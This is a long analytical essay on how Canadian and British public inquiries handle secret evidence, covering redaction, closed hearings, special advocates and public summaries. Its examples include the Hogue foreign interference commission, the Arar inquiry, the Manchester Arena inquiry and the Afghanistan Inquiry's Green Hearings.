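Local Government Lawyer reports that critics objected to the ministers' powers before the Act came into force. Their concern was reasonable, because the minister who issues a restriction notice may run the department under investigation. A Canadian minister who wants to suppress part of a commission's report must be ready to persuade a judge that release would cause injury, whereas a British minister's notice stands unless someone challenges it in court.

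That challenge is made by judicial review, in which a court considers whether a decision was lawful but does not normally remake it. In Canada, by contrast, the judge in a section 38 case decides what can be disclosed. Judicial review can still protect an inquiry from the government. When the Cabinet Office challenged the Covid inquiry's demand for unredacted documents, the court dismissed the case, according to the law firm Hill Dickinson. But that dispute was about what the chair could read, and a court might defer more to a minister who invoked national security to stop her from publishing it.

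| | Canada | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Who objects | The Attorney General, for the federal government | A minister, or anyone who applies to the chair |
| Who decides | The Attorney General, then a Federal Court judge; a certificate can block the judge's order | The minister by notice, or the chair by order; a court can review either |
| What test applies | Is it relevant, would release cause injury, and which public interest weighs more? | Does another law require secrecy, would it help the inquiry, or does the public interest need it? |
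| How long it takes | Ten days' wait for a listed commission, 30 days for the Attorney General's decision; just over ten months to a ruling in the Arar case | No fixed time for a notice or order; normally 14 days to start a court challenge |

### Why Hogue never went to court

The Foreign Interference Commission had far more secret material than the Arar inquiry, yet it never asked the Federal Court to rule on any of it. Hogue says she made clear that she was ready to go to court if necessary. Her lawyers contested the government's redactions and in some cases obtained versions with fewer. Sometimes she accepted a redaction under protest so a document could come out in time. Disputes over the public summaries of closed hearings never reached a judge either.

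One explanation is that the threat of court was enough. The government knew from the Arar case that a judge might reject its weaker claims and order the release of embarrassing material, and that the commission's lawyers would argue with full knowledge of the documents. So it had a reason to give up doubtful claims early and keep the strong ones. The passages it restored fit this account, as does the extra information that Hogue was able to publish in her final report after the hearings ended.

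The other explanation is that the commission had no time to sue. Michael Nesbitt, a law professor at the University of Calgary, told the inquiry in January 2024 that court should be a last option, because such cases generally take too long for a report due in three months, or even in ten or eleven. If Hogue had given notice on 1 February 2024 and the case had moved as fast as Arar's, the ruling would have come in early December, seven months after her initial report and less than eight weeks before her final one. An appeal would probably have lasted beyond the end of the inquiry. The government's lawyers could have worked this out too. Hogue writes that the section 38 process is laborious and that going to court would have been "far from ideal".

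Hogue could have done what O'Connor did. He published his report with the gaps in it and fought over them afterwards, so his deadline gave the government no advantage. He was in a better position to do so, because his commission still had a second report to write, on police oversight, and so still had lawyers. Hogue's work ended with her final report. She may not have tried this because nothing left in dispute was worth a lawsuit, or because there would soon be no commission left to bring one.

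Both explanations are probably partly right. The threat of court seems to have helped with individual passages, particularly where the government's claim was weak. The deadline limited how many passages the commission could contest, and it would have made a government refusal on an especially important one very hard to overcome before the report was due. Outsiders can't tell how often that happened because the relevant passages are still secret. To have a stronger position, a commission would need terms of reference that kept a few of its lawyers in place after the report, with authority to finish any dispute in court.

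### Does Canada claim too much secrecy?

The Centre for Free Expression, a research and advocacy centre at Toronto Metropolitan University, took part in Hogue's early hearings on secrecy. Its lawyers set out their criticism in the centre's *How Can There Be a Public Inquiry into Foreign Interference* (2024). Officials had stressed how badly Canada would suffer if its allies stopped trusting it with their intelligence, but the lawyers thought this overstated because Canada already has a reputation for claiming too much secrecy. They quoted the testimony of Richard Fadden, a former CSIS director, that "our close allies are much, much more open than we are".

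The lawyers' main example was old records. The United States automatically declassifies most secret records after 25 years, and Britain has moved from a 30-year rule to a 20-year one. Canada has had no automatic rule since 1983. They cited a *Globe and Mail* report about university researchers who wanted century-old files on First World War conscription and had to complain to the Information Commissioner for six years to get them.

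Nesbitt gave the inquiry a plausible reason why officials might over-claim secrecy. An official who releases too much risks a reprimand or even a criminal charge. One who releases too little faces at most a long argument with whoever asked, and may have changed jobs before it ends. The Arar case also suggests over-claiming, since the government had spent months in court defending the secrecy of passages that were already public.

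Hogue accepts much of this. She also believes that officials over-classify documents, and she thinks that the lack of a declassification system contributes to a culture of secrecy. But she had read much of the material, which the centre's lawyers had not, and she concluded that some of it had to stay secret because foreign intelligence services would read whatever she published. She adds that witnesses and participants, including people who pressed hard for openness, generally agreed that some secrets were necessary. To counter over-claiming, she made the government defend each redaction individually.

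The two positions are mostly about different things, so they conflict less than they seem to. Automatic declassification would not have helped Hogue, whose most important documents were only a few years old, but it would help later readers check her work. Canada has set no date for automatic declassification. Under a 25-year rule, most records of the 2019 election would open in 2044, and historians could then judge whether the passages she agreed to leave out deserved protection.

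## Redacting documents

Redacting a document means removing or covering parts of it so that the rest can be made public. Canada's Foreign Interference Commission received unredacted intelligence for its own use, so security reviewers examined a document for redaction only when the commission wanted to use it publicly. Before her main hearings, Commissioner Marie-Josée Hogue tested how well this process would work for the tens of thousands of classified documents she was collecting. It wouldn't work at that scale, so she had to choose which documents to press to have released.

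### Who reads the document

The Department of Justice Canada's *Institutional Report on the Protection of Information in the National or Public Interest*, written for the commission, describes the procedure. The government's litigation team first worked out which agency owned each document, meaning the one that had produced it or first received it. Every agency with information in the document then told the team what it wanted to cut and why. The team marked those passages with see-through electronic highlighting and sent the file back so that the agency could check that the marks covered the right words. Officials call this the "colour sign-off".

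CSIS documents went through a slightly different process. CSIS reviewed them first, and the lawyers blacked out the passages it had cut before other agencies saw the documents, so those agencies did not have to review text that had already been removed. At the end, every agency involved read the documents as the public would see them, in case anything harmful remained.

Each agency also has its own layers of review. At the RCMP, analysts propose redactions, then a group of subject experts, another expert and the department's lawyers review them in turn. CSIS reviewers read every word, often many times, and work out where each piece of information came from, how sensitive that source is and what CSIS has already said publicly.

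The government's lawyers accept that a document's classification may point to harm from its release but doesn't prove it, so a reviewer has to ask what a hostile reader would learn from a particular phrase. The phrase might identify a human source or reveal an interception method. It might also tell people that they are under investigation, and they could then change their habits or feed CSIS false information. Reviewers also need to protect gaps in Canada's knowledge. If a report gets half of a foreign official's plans right, its release would show that official which half Canada had missed.

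An agency can't release allies' information without asking them. Leah West, a Carleton law professor and former Justice Department national security lawyer, said in the Foreign Interference Commission's *Public Hearing Volume 2* (2024) that Canada has sometimes been reluctant even to ask, for fear that the request would make it look unreliable. Canada may therefore black out a passage on an ally's behalf when the ally never objected to releasing it. Courts have sometimes expected agencies to ask anyway.

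### How harmless details add up

Reviewers also cut details that look harmless, because a foreign intelligence service could combine them with others. The government relied on this "mosaic effect" in the Arar case. Suppose one released document shows that Canadian officials knew about a private dinner at a consulate, and another, from a different agency, shows that they had the seating plan by the next morning. Neither document names a source, but the consulate knows who had seen the seating plan and can narrow its suspects to those people.

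Information that is already public can do harm in this way too. David Vigneault, then the director of CSIS, gave an example in the Foreign Interference Commission's *Public Hearings Volume 4* (2024). A classified report might include openly available facts about a particular place, and their appearance in the report would show what CSIS knew or was interested in. A secret briefing written mostly from newspapers may therefore have more than one or two lines that need covering.

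The Department of Justice Canada's *National Security Confidentiality Review of 13 Selected Documents* (2023), a letter to the commission, contains the fullest case for the mosaic effect. The government's lawyers argued that foreign states gather fragments over many years, from public releases as well as espionage and data theft, and can use artificial intelligence and location data to join them up. They cited a press article reporting that China had used such methods to dismantle a network of CIA sources, and that dozens of people had died as a result. The article was about stolen data, so it is better evidence of what a capable intelligence service can do with fragments than of the danger in a redacted document. But many of the investigations Hogue was examining were still active, and she planned to publish a lot of material about them quickly, which would have made the fragments easier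 to join.

The Arar ruling had required the government to show how the effect applied to the particular information in dispute. The government's lawyers admitted in their letter that they might not always be able to explain why one detail would be harmful by itself. That is a fair description of the problem, but a commission that accepted it as a reason for cutting information could never refuse a cut. A commission can reasonably ask which other facts a detail would combine with, and who is likely to have them. The lawyers attached a classified annex that explained the harm in detail using one example from the documents, so agencies can evidently give specific reasons when they have to.

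### Thirteen documents, 200 hours

The letter was the government's reply to a test in which the commission's lawyers chose 13 documents and asked the government to prepare them for publication. Five were CSIS intelligence reports and two were CSIS national security briefs, and most of the 13 were only a few pages long. The government returned them on 15 December 2023, with classified copies that showed the reason for each redaction.

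In the Foreign Interference Commission's *Final Report. Volume 2* (2025), Hogue describes the results of the redactions as "striking". One document was a 32-page assessment, classified Secret, of the government's protocol for dealing with serious incidents during an election. The reviewers removed about four lines, and the whole report was still understandable. Other documents were impossible to understand, and the CSIS documents were almost entirely blacked out.

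Staff at five agencies had spent more than 200 hours on the redactions. Reviewers usually trace every statement back to the raw intelligence to confirm that the statement is accurate and to establish how the agency obtained the information. This requires people who know the intelligence, so the government had taken experts away from collecting and analysing it. The lawyers wrote that such a review was "not sustainable if replicated over a longer term".

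Two hundred hours for 13 documents is about 15 hours each. The government gave the commission roughly 40,000 classified documents, which would have taken about 615,000 hours at the same rate. That is about 340 years of work for one full-time employee working 1,800 hours a year.

This figure shows only the scale of the problem, because the 13 documents weren't a random sample. The commission picked them from the early deliveries, and more than half were CSIS products, which are especially slow to review. Reviewers would also have become faster as the same facts came up again. But they would have had to keep more documents consistent with one another, and Daniel Rogers, the prime minister's deputy national security adviser, expected the effort to grow in proportion to the number of documents.

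The government also had a reason to make redaction look impractical. It wanted the commission to rely more on summaries and closed hearings, and its officials would draft many of the summaries. But even if the average document had needed only a tenth of the time it estimated, the work would have occupied about 25 experts full time for as long as the commission existed. Hogue accepted the government's assessment and doubted that it could have finished the work until well after her inquiry ended.

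### Why similar facts came out cleanly elsewhere

Hogue noticed that some documents with very similar information had far fewer redactions. The difference came from their intended readers. A CSIS intelligence report typically passes on one specific piece of information, without analysis, to a few officials with the clearance and need to know. Vigneault called this raw intelligence, and Hogue found that such reports often contain highly sensitive details about sources or methods. Many of the 13 documents were, in Vigneault's words, "full of secrets" by design.

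Authors who expect a wider readership inside government write without the details that would point to a source. This is probably why the 32-page assessment needed only one small cut. An analyst could write that a foreign state tried to influence a local contest, and that sentence could be published as it stands. An intelligence officer might report the same fact by writing that a named consular official told a named associate on a certain evening which candidate to help. If a reviewer removed everything in the second version that points to the source, hardly any words would be left.

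A fully redacted page therefore does not necessarily mean that the public cannot know the underlying fact, because the same fact may appear in another document that needs few cuts. But that document leaves out how the agency knew, which readers need in order to judge whether the claim is reliable. It may also not show who in government knew what, and when. For example, Hogue's findings cover CSIS's recall of a brief about a 2019 party nomination contest, and a general assessment of foreign interference could not have replaced the documents about the recall.

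### Choosing which documents to fight for

After the test, Hogue gave up on obtaining a public version of every relevant document. Some documents weren't useful to the public, and many repeated one another. Her lawyers instead identified the most important ones and, where several conveyed the same information, looked for those that would be easiest to release. They then agreed with the government on redactions or, if these would leave too little, on a summary.

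When commission counsel challenged a redaction, the question went back to the agency's experts and then to an assistant deputy minister, a senior official who could restore the text. The government's lawyers acknowledged that this official might find that someone had redacted text by mistake or overrated the risk. Harder cases went up to the deputy minister or the head of the agency, who at CSIS was Vigneault. The Privy Council Office could bring agencies together and question their positions but couldn't overrule them. If the commission still disagreed, it could begin the section 38 process.

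Hogue's standard was in one respect easier for the government to meet than a judge's would have been. Her terms of reference required the government to show that release *could* injure the critical interests of Canada or its allies, national defence or national security, whereas a judge would have asked whether it *would*. A redaction that satisfied the commission might therefore have failed in court, though the commission could still use that possibility in its negotiations.

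To keep to its hearing dates, the commission sometimes accepted redactions under protest. Counsel reserved the right to contest them later, and obtained fuller versions of some documents while the hearings continued.

This was a sensible compromise, since a redacted document is more useful at a hearing than no document. But participants couldn't question a witness about passages released after that witness had testified. Commission counsel could question officials about those passages in private, so the loss fell on people without clearance. They also had to trust the commission's choice of documents, because they couldn't request ones they didn't know existed. Favouring the documents that are easiest to release will also tend to fill the public record with general assessments rather than the reports they are based on. Hogue nevertheless considers the amount of sensitive information she made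 public "unprecedented".

### Over-classification

Officials over-classify when they give information more protection than the likely harm from its release justifies. For example, about four lines made the whole 32-page assessment Secret, because a document takes the level of its most sensitive sentence. Vigneault told the Foreign Interference Commission that authors mark each paragraph with its own level in only some documents. If they always did, reviewers would know where to look first, but they would still need to read the other paragraphs because of the mosaic effect.

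Repeated review can also lead to excessive redaction. Michael Nesbitt, the Calgary law professor, told the Foreign Interference Commission that a second reviewer has the same incentive to withhold too much as the first. That reviewer is more likely to add cuts than to challenge a colleague's, so an important document, which more people will check, may end up more heavily redacted. The government presents its repeated reviews as quality control. They probably do catch dangerous details that one person would miss, but Nesbitt's point explains why they are much worse at catching unnecessary cuts. Somebody has to have the job of arguing for release, and in Hogue's inquiry that was mainly commission counsel.

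Justice Dennis O'Connor had reached a similar view from the Arar inquiry, in a passage that Nesbitt read out. O'Connor thought it understandable that officials had been cautious at first, but he found that their excessive claims had made an already difficult process less open and less fair, and had made people cynical about the legitimate claims. He urged governments to limit their claims from the outset and to resist using secrecy to avoid embarrassment.

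Hogue made two proposals in the Foreign Interference Commission's *Final Report. Volume 5* (2025). First, agencies that share intelligence with people outside the usual security circle should use more open sources and produce more documents that are "written to release". Such documents draw on secret material but leave out whatever would reveal its origin, so they can carry a lower classification or none. Second, the government should give priority to a declassification system, which would let it publish information when that served the public interest and did not unduly harm national security. Officials had done some work on such a system but never finished it. Hogue set no deadline for either proposal, though she asked the government to report to Parliament on its progress within a year.

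Writing to release is the more promising proposal for a future inquiry. The author knows which details are sensitive, so leaving them out takes much less effort than having several agencies look for them years later. But officials will still need raw reports, and the proposal doesn't change how reviewers treat them. Neither proposal gives reviewers a reason to avoid cutting too much.

### How a bad redaction shows itself

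A reader can tell almost nothing from a single redaction about whether it was justified. Unjustified redactions tend to be found by comparison, when the same information appears unredacted in another document or is already public, as some of the disputed facts in the Arar case were. A redaction is also suspect if the agency drops it at the first challenge, or can give only a general reason that would fit any sentence in the file. The government gave the commission a coding guide that identified the harm used to justify each redaction in the 13 documents, which let the commission's lawyers look for weak justifications.

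The opposite mistake, leaving too much visible, can go unnoticed until somebody exploits it. Withholding the sensitive item itself may not be enough. Outsiders once rebuilt cockpit audio from an image that accident investigators had released. To prevent such mistakes, every agency reads the whole public version in a final check, which depends on the readers' ability to imagine what someone else could do with the material.

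The coding guide was classified, so the public could not tell whether a redaction protected an informant's life or hid an ally's low opinion of someone. A public code with a few broad categories would help readers judge the redactions. It would need careful use, though, because marking a single line "human source" would tell a foreign intelligence service that there was an informant to look for.

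## Hearing evidence in private and testing it

An inquiry can show a redacted document in a public hearing, but the official who wrote it may be unable to explain it there, because how the agency learned something and how sure it was are usually secret. Inquiries therefore hear some witnesses in private, without most of the people who would normally challenge them. If nobody who remains questions these witnesses well, a mistaken or evasive answer can end up in the inquiry's findings without the public noticing.

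### When the room closes

The Canadian cabinet decided in advance when Marie-Josée Hogue had to close a hearing of the Foreign Interference Commission. She had to hear evidence in private, without the other parties or their lawyers, if the Attorney General asked her to and she herself thought that disclosure could injure national security or the other interests that her terms of reference protected. The word "could" set a low threshold, and once both conditions were met, she could not keep the hearing open on the ground that the public interest in hearing the evidence was stronger.

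The commission's rules, which Hogue reprints in her final report, required the government to give a reason for each proposed redaction and to respond within three days if commission counsel asked it to reconsider. The rule on hearings was looser than the terms of reference, because it required a closed hearing whenever the government asserted that evidence was sensitive and did not mention the commissioner's opinion. Most of the argument about secrecy seems to have been over documents and summaries, before and after witnesses testified.

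Hogue held six days of closed hearings in early 2024, before the public hearings on the 2019 and 2021 elections, and about three more weeks that summer, before the public hearings in the autumn. This order let her lawyers prepare summaries of the private evidence for participants to use in public, and helped the lawyers learn what they could safely ask.

Questions asked in public could also be answered in private. Participants' lawyers, who had not seen the secret material, sometimes asked a public witness a question that the witness could not answer without disclosing it. The witness or a lawyer would object, and someone would write the question down. If commission counsel thought the inquiry needed the answer, Hogue obtained it in a secure setting, though the participant who had asked might never learn it.

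### Who is left to challenge the witness

Only the witness, Hogue, her staff and the government's representatives could stay in a closed hearing. In the public hearings, the participants together generally had as much time to question a witness as commission counsel did. The closed hearings lacked this questioning, and commission counsel had to make up for it.

The same lawyers had requested the documents, interviewed many of the witnesses and negotiated with the government over what it would release, so they knew the files better than any newcomer could. The rules also let them ask leading questions, which suggest an answer and are standard in cross-examination. But lawyers who have spent months assembling an account of events are not in the best position to notice its flaws. They may also hesitate to press a government witness when they need the government's help with the next batch of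 documents. Nothing in Hogue's account suggests that her lawyers held back, but nobody outside the room can check.

Justice Dennis O'Connor divided the work differently in the Arar inquiry. His commission counsel cross-examined officials in private, after asking Maher Arar's lawyers and others what they would want to know. He also appointed Ronald Atkey as amicus curiae, or "friend of the court", to argue against the government's requests for secrecy. Atkey, a former cabinet minister and the first chair of the committee that reviewed CSIS, had clearance to read the secret material. His role did not include representing Arar or testing whether the evidence was true, but it gave one person an undivided duty to press for openness, so commission counsel did not have to contest every secrecy request themselves. Hogue's rules on national security evidence do not provide for such a lawyer.

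A special advocate is a security-cleared lawyer with a wider role, who reads the secret evidence, questions witnesses in private and argues for a particular person whom the court has shut out. Britain introduced special advocates in 1997, after the European Court of Human Rights found that people facing deportation on national security grounds had no adequate way to contest secret evidence. Canada followed in 2008, after its Supreme Court struck down a similar system. The weakness is that special advocates normally can't discuss the secret material with the person they represent. If a secret report places a man at a meeting in Toronto on a certain date, for example, his special advocate can't ask him where he was that day, even though he may have been in hospital.

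Special advocates can win further disclosure. In litigation over the Afghanistan Inquiry, the special advocates for the bereaved Afghan families negotiated an agreement that turned some of the closed material into open summaries. This also helped their opponent, who could then use the summaries.

The remaining option is to clear a participant's own lawyer. This lawyer knows the case and has the client's trust, but must keep secrets from that client. The Afghanistan Inquiry does this in its ordinary closed hearings, where cleared lawyers for the Ministry of Defence and for the soldiers may attend. The bereaved families have no cleared lawyers there and cannot attend.

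Hogue would have had trouble copying that. Clearances had already delayed her own staff, and she probably couldn't have obtained them for the lawyers of ten or so parties before the first hearings. One or two special advocates for all the excluded parties would have been more realistic but still difficult, because the parties included both politicians the media had linked to China and politicians China had targeted. An amicus like Atkey would have been the easiest addition because he would have had no clients whose interests could conflict.

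### What MI5's officers said in private

The Manchester Arena Inquiry is the best evidence that private questioning can change an inquiry's findings. It examined the bombing of 22 May 2017, in which Salman Abedi killed 22 people at the end of a concert. Sir John Saunders, a retired High Court judge, initially led the inquests into the deaths. He found, as the coroner in the Litvinenko case had, that he could not investigate properly without secret material that an inquest could not consider, so the government replaced the inquests with a statutory inquiry.

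MI5, Britain's domestic security service, had received two pieces of intelligence about Abedi in the months before the attack. It said publicly that its officers had judged at the time that neither concerned terrorism. A senior officer, whom the inquiry called Witness J, spoke for MI5 at the public hearings. In the closed hearings, Saunders heard from officers who had handled the intelligence.

The officers' evidence didn't match MI5's corporate account. In his report of March 2023, Saunders said the corporate account looked more like a justification after the event than a record of what the officers had thought. One officer had thought the second piece of intelligence might point to a pressing national security concern, but had not discussed it with colleagues straight away or written it up the same day. Saunders found that MI5 had missed a significant opportunity because of the delay. If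 it had acted, it might have learned enough to have Abedi followed to the car where he had stored his explosives. Saunders thought there was a realistic possibility that this would have prevented the attack, but he could not say it was probable.

The public still doesn't know what the intelligence was, but Saunders could say publicly that the official account had been wrong, because that conclusion revealed no source. The conclusion would have been very hard to reach from documents alone, or from Witness J's evidence.

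This is a reason to be cautious about witnesses who speak for an institution. Hogue's rules allowed a senior official to give evidence on an agency's behalf, and her lawyers often interviewed officials in panels, which she found efficient. Both methods work well for explaining how an agency is organised. But if the question is why somebody did nothing with a report, an officer sitting beside colleagues has an incentive to repeat the agreed version. The Manchester inquiry suggests questioning that officer alone and comparing the answers with what the agency has already told the public.

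### Witnesses who fear being identified

Some witnesses need privacy because someone might retaliate against them. Under Hogue's rules, anyone could apply in confidence to give evidence with protections. She could let a witness use initials, even when swearing the oath, forbid photographs and remove identifying details from the transcript and her report. She could also hear the witness without the public and without any or all of the participants, including the government, which stays in the room when a hearing is closed for national security. Being able to exclude the government matters to people who distrust Canadian officials as well as foreign ones.

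In autumn 2024 Hogue agreed to take affidavits, which are sworn written statements, from two people whom the public knows only as Person B and Person C. They feared reprisals for describing how the Chinese government works through community groups in Canada, and the commission sealed their affidavits. A sealed affidavit protects a witness better than a closed hearing because fewer people see the witness or hear their voice, but nobody who doubts the statement can ask a follow-up question.

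Hogue's private meetings with members of diaspora communities gave speakers still more protection but produced weaker evidence. People could talk freely about intimidation because they weren't testifying. However, what they said was unsworn, and no participant could challenge it. It could help Hogue understand how intimidation feels and where to look for proof, but it would not have been a fair basis for a finding against a named person.

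### The Green Hearings

The Afghanistan Inquiry had a harder version of this problem because some of its witnesses feared the armed forces it was investigating. They approached the inquiry directly and were unwilling to testify with anyone from the military, or connected with it, in the room. The inquiry's lawyers expected them to describe someone shooting a sleeping person in the head during a detention operation.

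In June 2025 Sir Charles Haddon-Cave, chair of the Independent Inquiry Relating to Afghanistan, ruled that he would hear vulnerable witnesses in what became known as Green Hearings. Apart from the witnesses' side, only essential inquiry staff could attend, along with about ten senior civilian decision-makers at the Ministry of Defence and their legal advisers. The decision-makers included the Defence Secretary, who had set up the inquiry. Haddon-Cave found these limits necessary to protect the witnesses' identities and ensure that they testified. The inquiry's *Inquiry update newsletter March 2026* (2026) describes the aim as giving vulnerable witnesses the greatest protection.

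The order excluded the government lawyers who represented about 150 serving and former military personnel, although those lawyers had security clearance and attended other closed hearings. As a compromise, they asked that two barristers and one solicitor be allowed to attend and keep what they heard to themselves. Haddon-Cave refused. He also refused to postpone the hearings until the 14-day period for a legal challenge had passed, and he finished them by early August.

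One of the 150 went to court in July 2025. Farbey (2026), in *R (Witness IIA126) v Chair of the Independent Inquiry Relating to Afghanistan*, identifies him only as someone who held a senior military position in Afghanistan. He is suing on his own behalf and the Defence Secretary chose not to contest the claim, though people have sometimes described the case as the ministry's, probably because government lawyers represent him. He fears that Haddon-Cave will criticise him based on evidence he has never seen, and that a criminal investigation could follow. He has no promise that prosecutors won't use his testimony against him. He also argues that the Green witnesses dictated terms to the inquiry.

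In the summer of 2025 the ministry's lawyers, worried that it was being left out, asked whether the inquiry had held any hearings that excluded even the ministry's small group. The inquiry's solicitor would neither confirm nor deny this. In March 2026 Haddon-Cave published the Independent Inquiry Relating to Afghanistan's *Open Ruling on the Approach in Principle to Restricted Closed Hearings*. It holds that he may exclude every participant from a hearing, including the Defence Secretary, and may for a time refuse to say whether the hearing happened.

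The ministry accepted that the power existed but objected on practical grounds. The Defence Secretary will receive the inquiry's full report, and once the inquiry ends he takes over its restriction orders and can relax them. The ministry argued that he can't do that without seeing the evidence, so keeping it from him for a few months would achieve little. The bereaved families answered that giving a minister the right to see everything would make the inquiry look dependent on the department it was investigating. Haddon-Cave agreed with the families. He pointed out that the Inquiries Act sets no limit on whom a chair may exclude, and that no other participant had brought a legal challenge in 2023, when he kept everyone except the Royal Military Police out of hearings about people who had spoken to its investigators in confidence.

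He sensibly justified concealing the hearing itself on the ground that colleagues might notice that someone was missing from work that day or had been near the building. That risk fades, so he said he could foresee no case for keeping a hearing secret permanently. He also said that total exclusion would be exceptional, and that a witness's general preference for a smaller audience would not justify it.

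The reasoning on his powers is convincing, but it doesn't settle what to promise a witness. If the witness mainly fears the ministry, the chair can guarantee secrecy only until the inquiry finishes. After that, protection depends on a minister deciding not to look at the evidence. Haddon-Cave notes that the minister would have to act fairly and respect the witness's human rights, which might mean hearing from the witness first. The military police thought the inquiry could not reliably assure witnesses that nobody in the ministry would learn of their evidence.

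In August 2026 Farbey ruled on how much of the secret material Witness IIA126 could see while his case was pending. His lawyers proposed a confidentiality ring, a named group who may read secret papers if they tell nobody else. Kate Grange, for the witness, argued that her team regularly handled such material and could make many of its legal arguments without consulting him. His special advocates agreed that a tightly limited ring of his lawyers would be safe. The other side replied that lawyers who know something their client doesn't are in an impossible position, particularly lawyers who worked for about 150 other potential witnesses. They also said that a ring would give him early access to much of what he was suing to obtain.

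Farbey refused. She weighed the material for herself rather than simply adopting the chair's view of what should stay secret, but where disclosure would damage national security, the law did not let her balance that damage against other interests. She thought the witness could not be neutral about information that might help him avoid prosecution, and that even careful people might let slip a harmless-looking detail which someone else could combine with others. Whether the Green Hearings were fair was left to a later hearing. Even if he wins, the witnesses have already testified, and his lawyers can question them only if Haddon-Cave calls them back.

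The families cannot attend any closed hearing, but they supported the Green Hearings because they would rather the inquiry heard the evidence without them than not at all.

The Patrick Finucane inquiry has yet to reach this stage. In November 2026 it still lacked the secure computers it needs to handle intelligence files, so its chair, Sir Gary Hickinbottom, has had little chance to show how he will deal with evidence that cannot be made public. He has the same powers as Haddon-Cave. Because of those powers, Finucane's family rejected an inquiry under the 2005 Act when ministers first offered one. Peter Cory, the Canadian judge whose account of the purpose of inquiries appears in the Westray case, had recommended a Finucane inquiry in 2004. He disliked the Act's restrictions so much that he said he would advise Canadian judges not to accept appointments under it.

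### Accused on evidence they cannot see

British and Canadian law both require an inquiry to warn people before criticising them, but they treat secret evidence differently. A British chair must send a warning letter that sets out the criticism, the facts behind it and the evidence for those facts. The contents are subject to any restriction order, so the chair can lawfully leave out restricted evidence. In Canada, Hogue concluded that she could not give meaningful notice of a finding and therefore could not make it.

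The British rule gives the chair more freedom but the accused person less protection. In his ruling, Haddon-Cave cites a 2025 Privy Council decision and accepts that fairness will very often require telling people at least the gist of the case against them, and that an inquiry owes them more the firmer its conclusions are. He adds that hearing evidence doesn't commit him to relying on it. He might, for example, use a Green witness's account to find a document or another witness whom he can question more openly. But if the secret account is his only evidence, he will have to choose between an unfair finding and an incomplete one.

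Hogue faced that choice over parliamentarians. In June 2024 the committee of parliamentarians with Top Secret clearance had reported, without naming anyone, that some of their colleagues were knowingly or half-knowingly helping foreign states. The pressure to publish the names was intense. *The Government's Capacity to Detect, Deter and Counter Foreign Interference* (Hogue, 2025) explains that intelligence agencies treat such names as sensitive even among officials. CSIS often masks the names of Canadians in the reports it shares with other departments, and an official who wants a name has to say why.

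Her commission checked the committee's claims against the underlying intelligence and found errors in both. Reporting on parliamentarians as a group, she found that a few had shown poor judgement, naivety or questionable ethics in their dealings with foreign officials, but she saw no evidence of parliamentarians conspiring with foreign states against Canada.

This was probably the fairest course open to her. Publishing names would have ended careers over reports that the people named could not read, some of which were mistaken. But her approach can also harm innocent people. Without names, voters can suspect anyone, and a parliamentarian wrongly described in the intelligence may not know there is anything to deny. A special advocate could have tested the reports on behalf of each person, but could not have asked that person about them. The commission might then have had more confidence in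 its private conclusions, but it still could not have published the names.

Secret evidence is easier to use in someone's favour, because an inquiry doesn't have to give people notice before clearing them. Han Dong, a Toronto member of Parliament, left the Liberal caucus in March 2023 after Global News reported an allegation that he had urged a Chinese diplomat to delay the release of two Canadians held in China. He denied it, and Hogue wrote in her final report that the classified information supported his denial. She could say so without describing the information, and Dong, who was a party to the inquiry, had no reason to contest it.

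## Writing public summaries and the final report

Marie-Josée Hogue could clear Han Dong without describing any secret evidence. Most of her findings needed more explanation, and the public could not read the documents behind them or attend the closed hearings. Her terms of reference required her to consider summarizing what she had to withhold. Her commission published summaries of private testimony and of the intelligence on particular topics, as well as a report whose secret details went into a separate supplement. These are easier to follow than a blacked-out page, but readers have to trust whoever decided what to include.

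### Summaries of private testimony

Commission counsel took detailed notes of their interviews instead of recording or transcribing them. If they thought they might use the evidence, they wrote a summary and sent it to the witness for corrections. When an interview touched on classified information, the government also reviewed the summary for secrets. The summary became the witness's evidence only when the witness formally adopted it, at a public hearing or in a sworn statement.

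This procedure protects witnesses from misquotation, but it also lets them tidy up an awkward answer, and without a recording nobody can check the original words. The later hearings were a partial safeguard. In the first phase of the inquiry, Hogue heard most government witnesses first in private and then in public, according to the initial report of the Foreign Interference Commission (2024), so she could notice if an official gave a softer answer in public.

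The Foreign Interference Commission and the government prepared the summaries of closed hearings together. The *In Camera Examination Summary* for senior CSIS officials, who testified in July 2024, is typical. It begins by noting that the government's lawyers could question the witnesses. It contains only evidence whose release, in Hogue's opinion, would not be injurious. She had to let the Attorney General argue against release before forming that opinion, and if they still disagreed, the dispute would have entered the section 38 process.

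Some summaries exist in two versions. The Foreign Interference Commission's *Interview Summary* for CSIS, from June 2024, is the public version of a classified summary that counsel put into evidence in the closed hearings. A reader with clearance could compare the two and see what the public version omits. Hogue also persuaded the government to let her publish summaries of four memoranda to Cabinet, which as far as she knows nobody had done before.

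### Summaries of intelligence by topic

The commission also asked the government for unclassified summaries of what its agencies knew about particular topics. CSIS wrote most of these "topical summaries", with contributions from five other departments and agencies, which also had to agree to the text. The organisations under examination therefore wrote part of the evidence. The commission held the underlying intelligence and could compare the summaries with it. However, the Foreign Interference Commission's *Notice Regarding Topical Summaries* explains that admitting a summary into evidence implied no judgement about whether the intelligence was true or strong.

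The government attached the same page to every topical summary, warning that the summary may be incomplete and that its information may come from a single source, or from someone who wanted to influence the agencies as much as inform them. Unless the text specifies otherwise, the reader can't tell when the agencies collected the information, what kind of source it came from or whether anything corroborates it. The drafters left out reliability ratings because a rating could itself disclose something harmful.

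CSIS's *Don Valley North (DVN) Liberal Party Nomination Race in 2019* has one page of warnings followed by about one page on the contest in which Dong became a Liberal candidate. CSIS described intelligence that buses had brought international students to vote for him, and that some students had received false documents because they did not live in the district. After the election, CSIS learned of intelligence that the Chinese consulate had made veiled threats about the students' visas and their families. CSIS did not say whether Dong knew of any of this.

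CSIS called the information it had reported before the election "not firmly substantiated". From that phrase, readers know which information to doubt. The page of warnings is less useful because it applies equally to every sentence in every summary, and it mainly protects the agencies if something turns out to be wrong.

A parliamentary committee described the same contest about two months later, also using CSIS reporting. According to the committee, CSIS had assessed that China's interference played a significant role in Dong's nomination. Someone who read only the committee's version would probably think CSIS was more certain than someone who read only the topical summary would.

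### Writing a report so that it can be released

That committee, the National Security and Intelligence Committee of Parliamentarians (NSICOP), wrote its report for cleared readers and took the secrets out afterwards. The law allows the prime minister, after consulting the committee's chair, to direct it to remove anything whose disclosure he believes would injure national security, national defence or international relations. The public version, *Special Report on Foreign Interference in Canada's Democratic Processes and Institutions* (2024), marks deletions with three asterisks and briefly describes longer missing passages in square brackets.

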